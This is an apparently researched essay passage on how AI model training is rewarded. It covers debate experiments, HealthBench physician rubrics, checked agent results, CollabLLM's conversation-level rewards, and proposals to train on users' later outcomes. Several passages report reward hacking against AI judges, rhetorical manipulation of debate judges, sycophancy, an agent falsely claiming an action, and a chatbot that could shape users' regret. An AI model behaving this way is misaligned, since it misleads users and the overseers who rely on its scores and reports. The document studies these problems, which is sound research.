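| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

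Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it, and asked them to judge specific factual claims. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time after a single adviser argued against it. Debate beat the single adviser by 15 percentage points among judges who accepted the consensus. Among sceptics, the people a developer would most want to help, the advantage was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

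Carro and colleagues used ten technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Their result is weaker, though it looks more impressive. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates and 53 of them ended up right, which is not clearly better than guessing. This group also happened to start 10 points below the group with the single adviser. If many were guessing, just answering again would have moved them back towards 50 percent.

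Pooling several judges' answers looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups after a debate, giving confident judges more weight, the groups were right 65 percent of the time, up from 46 percent before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

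Debaters can also win by rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side tried to sway them with jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. The researchers gave these tricks to the right and wrong sides equally often, and verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent interval, 2.9 to 14.2).

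The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated versions that had swayed at least one AI judge. The effects might cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks. The rules also matter, because rebuttals in this study could not introduce new evidence, so a debater could not use the final turn to supply a fact that the other side had left out.

The studies described so far tested debate only as an aid to judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used it to train models, with an AI judge providing the reward. Accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary training against the judge but stayed near its peak under debate training. It still levelled off below the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers. The experiment did not cover tasks without an answer key, where developers most need a substitute for one.

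Debate could have helped the shopper, as long as both debaters had the product data. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to apologize to a friend, because the debaters can make good cases for opposite advice, and neither knows how the friend will react or what the user will value later.

### Physicians and HealthBench

Evidence is of limited use to raters who aren't trained to weigh it, so some developers ask experts to write the criteria for judging answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models' answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Chinese medical practice and guidelines, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

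Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a grader decides only whether the reply meets it. A reply's score is

points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose someone writes that their father has chest pain and is sweating. To use invented numbers, a physician might give a reply 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why in plain language, 5 for asking what medicines he takes, and −8 for suggesting that they wait and see. A reply that says only to call an ambulance gets 10 out of 20, or 50 percent, and so does one that explains the danger and asks about medicines but never mentions an ambulance.

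*ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring, because points on some criteria make up for failing others. It instead requires a reply to meet enough of the criteria together. Length can also affect automated grading. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, adjusts its score for reply length.

Experts can still disagree when a judgement is broken into criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on individual criteria, usually with two physicians to a case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35 percent of cases. The physicians clearly did better than chance, but not by a wide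 margin.

Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few physicians would hardly help. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Fuller case descriptions might help somewhat, although these problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. OpenAI's AI grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for a physician, but its verdicts on borderline replies are about as uncertain.

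Expertise does seem to improve the criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing criteria written by a language model with experts' criteria raised AI judges' accuracy by about 27 percent on one test. Developers can also use expert criteria to train models. For *ClinAlign* (2026), a language model drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, physicians revised them, and an AI judge used the revised rubrics to score a model's answers during training. However, the earlier experiment with medical rubrics showed that a model's rubric score can keep rising after its answers have started to get worse.

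*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing test, argues that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. Physicians choose how many points each criterion is worth, and readers can't tell why one is worth more than another. The criticism is fair, though a criterion such as asking what the person is most worried about may be sensible without a clinical trial to support it.

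HealthBench also provides little information about what happens to patients. Under its grading instructions, which appear in an updated version of *MEDIC* (2024), the grader scores only the last reply in the conversation. The score doesn't measure whether the person understood the advice, could afford to follow it or got better. Planorama's users preferred plans that looked sound and then failed to carry them out, and a physician could likewise approve a reply that looks sound but fails in practice. Expert rubrics mainly correct for a lay rater's lack of medical knowledge and don't extend the period over which a reply is judged.

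### Checked results

Another approach is to reward what the model achieved. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, in which AI agents work through 100 cases in a simulated system of patient records. Programs check whether the agent left the records in the right state, and rubrics cover its reasoning and documentation. An agent that only claimed to have ordered a test would fail the programs' check, however convincing its summary was.

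Such checks close part of the information gap, because the reward no longer depends on the model's own account. But Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete check may accept work that doesn't meet the user's need, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests.

Even a complete check covers only what the developer thought to test. A program can pass every test and still be too convoluted for its owner to change later. Checking an essay also misses what the student learned, and checking a travel plan misses how much effort the planning took. Developers can add checks for some of these problems once someone notices them, but no automated check can determine whether the trip was a good idea.

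### Rewards for whole conversations

People often ask for something before they have worked out what they want. A model rewarded for each reply separately has little reason to ask clarifying questions, because a question solves nothing by itself. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model's replies according to how well the rest of the conversation was likely to go.

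For each possible reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average score of the resulting conversations, where a conversation's score was

task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success was measured, for example, by whether the final code passed its tests. The second term penalizes the amount of text, with λ setting how severe the penalty is. An AI judge scored interactivity from 0 to 1.

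Suppose each thousand tokens lowers the reward by 0.2 and interactivity always adds 0.5. If the model guesses what the user wants, corrections bring the conversation to 3,000 tokens and it succeeds 40 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3. If the model asks a question first, the conversation takes 1,500 tokens and succeeds 80 percent of the time, for an average of 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. Asking first therefore gives a higher average reward, even though the question alone doesn't complete the task.

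In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model asked which options the user wanted and produced code that passed every test. A reward for immediate helpfulness had favored the original model's reply because it looked more complete.

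Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5 percent in task performance over the original model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. Accuracy in maths rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent, and the pass rate for code rose from 11 to 13 percent. For documents, task success meant similarity to an existing article, which is a poor measure of whether a document serves the person who wants it.

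Training also made the model ask clarifying questions when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, but it answered 72 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 percent.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model spent 10 percent less time and were 18 percent more satisfied than those who used the original. Saving time is a real benefit, but participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the saving may come more from shorter replies than from finishing in fewer turns. Nobody else graded the documents, so the test with people relied largely on users' ratings, even though the method was designed to look past their immediate reactions.

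This reward covers a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Like hindsight ratings, it uses a simulation to estimate later effects that the rater can't observe, but the simulated user has a fixed goal and leaves when the task is done. The interactivity score could also cause problems in a companion chatbot, where holding users' attention may be bad for them.

### Written standards for welfare

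OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both address the user's longer-term interests. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should not flatter users or change its position just to agree with them, and should give honest criticism when someone asks for feedback on their work. A revision in October 2025 added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

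Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should avoid being paternalistic or moralizing.

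These passages address the value gap, which better evidence can't close, and give an annotator or an AI judge a reason to prefer an unwelcome answer. But the annotator or judge still has to apply them, usually working from the text of a conversation, and must guess which kinds of reliance a user they have never met would endorse.

There is little direct evidence on how much such rules change behavior. Naveed and Fain found that instructing a model to judge claims on their merits made it much harder to talk out of a correct answer, so written rules can have a large effect. But publishing rules may not be enough, since OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite published principles that discouraged sycophancy. Rules can also be badly written, like the rubrics that rewarded agreement in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. None of these cases shows whether users fared better under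 written rules.

### A mode trained on later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The default mode could stay as it is for coding or summaries. People who wanted help with their lives could choose the new mode and say whether the model should act as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The model would have to explain its objections briefly, and users could overrule it.

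One example is a user who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, but no rating of a single reply would show this. The mode would instead reward delayed outcomes such as less regret, greater clarity and progress towards the user's goals.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that differ greatly in cost. The cheapest is a score for features of a reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or offering emotional support without endorsing the user's conclusion. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes, because otherwise the score would be another proxy that might not track user welfare.

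Another option, which takes more resources, is a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The developer can use its predictions to reward each reply without waiting for the outcome. In potential-based shaping, the extra reward for a reply is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after a comforting reply, and rises to 0.7 after a question that makes the user think. The comforting reply earns −0.1 and the question earns +0.3.

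By convention, the prediction drops to 0 when the conversation ends, which adds −0.7. The extra rewards then sum to −0.5, the negative of the starting prediction. Every conversation from that starting point gets the same total extra reward, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. It only helps training find that policy sooner. The developer still needs real outcomes to define a good policy.

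The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by what happened afterwards. A developer would prefer a conversation that led to less regret over one after which the user said, "I wish I'd seen it sooner." The developer doesn't need a theory about which reply was responsible, but someone has to collect the outcomes.

One difficulty with follow-up surveys is the number of people they require. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises the share of users who don't regret a decision from 60 to 65 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 1,500 survey replies from users of each version. If one user in ten answers, the developer would have to contact 15,000 people per version, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

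Attributing the outcome to a particular reply is even harder. Between the advice and the follow-up, the user may have talked to friends, changed their mind or been lucky. Random assignment can show that one version leads to less regret on average, but not which of a hundred replies made the difference. Training requires at least a rough estimate of that, and a longer delay makes each outcome weaker evidence about any one reply.

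The chatbot can also influence regret, unlike the resolution of a television in the simulated store. If it keeps talking to someone after they quit a job, it can make the decision seem wise, and training that rewards low regret could teach it to do so. Developers would need to measure some outcomes that the chatbot can't change by making the decision seem wise, such as whether the person found work or met a goal they had set beforehand.

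Following people after intimate conversations also reduces their privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and propose that companies collect as little data as possible and only from users who agree. Yet they also want the mode to detect signs such as lost sleep, growing distress and repeated requests for reassurance, which requires tracking a user over time. For studies of whether a mode works, they propose established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Such a scale is probably too general to reveal much about the effect of one conversation.

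Letting users choose the mode addresses much of the paternalism objection, but other people affected by the advice, such as a partner the user is quarrelling with, have no say in that choice. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others, because a user's lack of regret would not show whether others were harmed.

Some critics would leave training alone and rely on instructions and product features, which are cheaper and easier to change. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for immediate approval would keep counteracting these measures. Naveed and Fain's result gives the critics some support, though the instruction in that study did not detectably improve people's emails. Anderson and colleagues have not trained a model for the mode they propose, so it is still unknown whether training on later outcomes would help users more than a good instruction.
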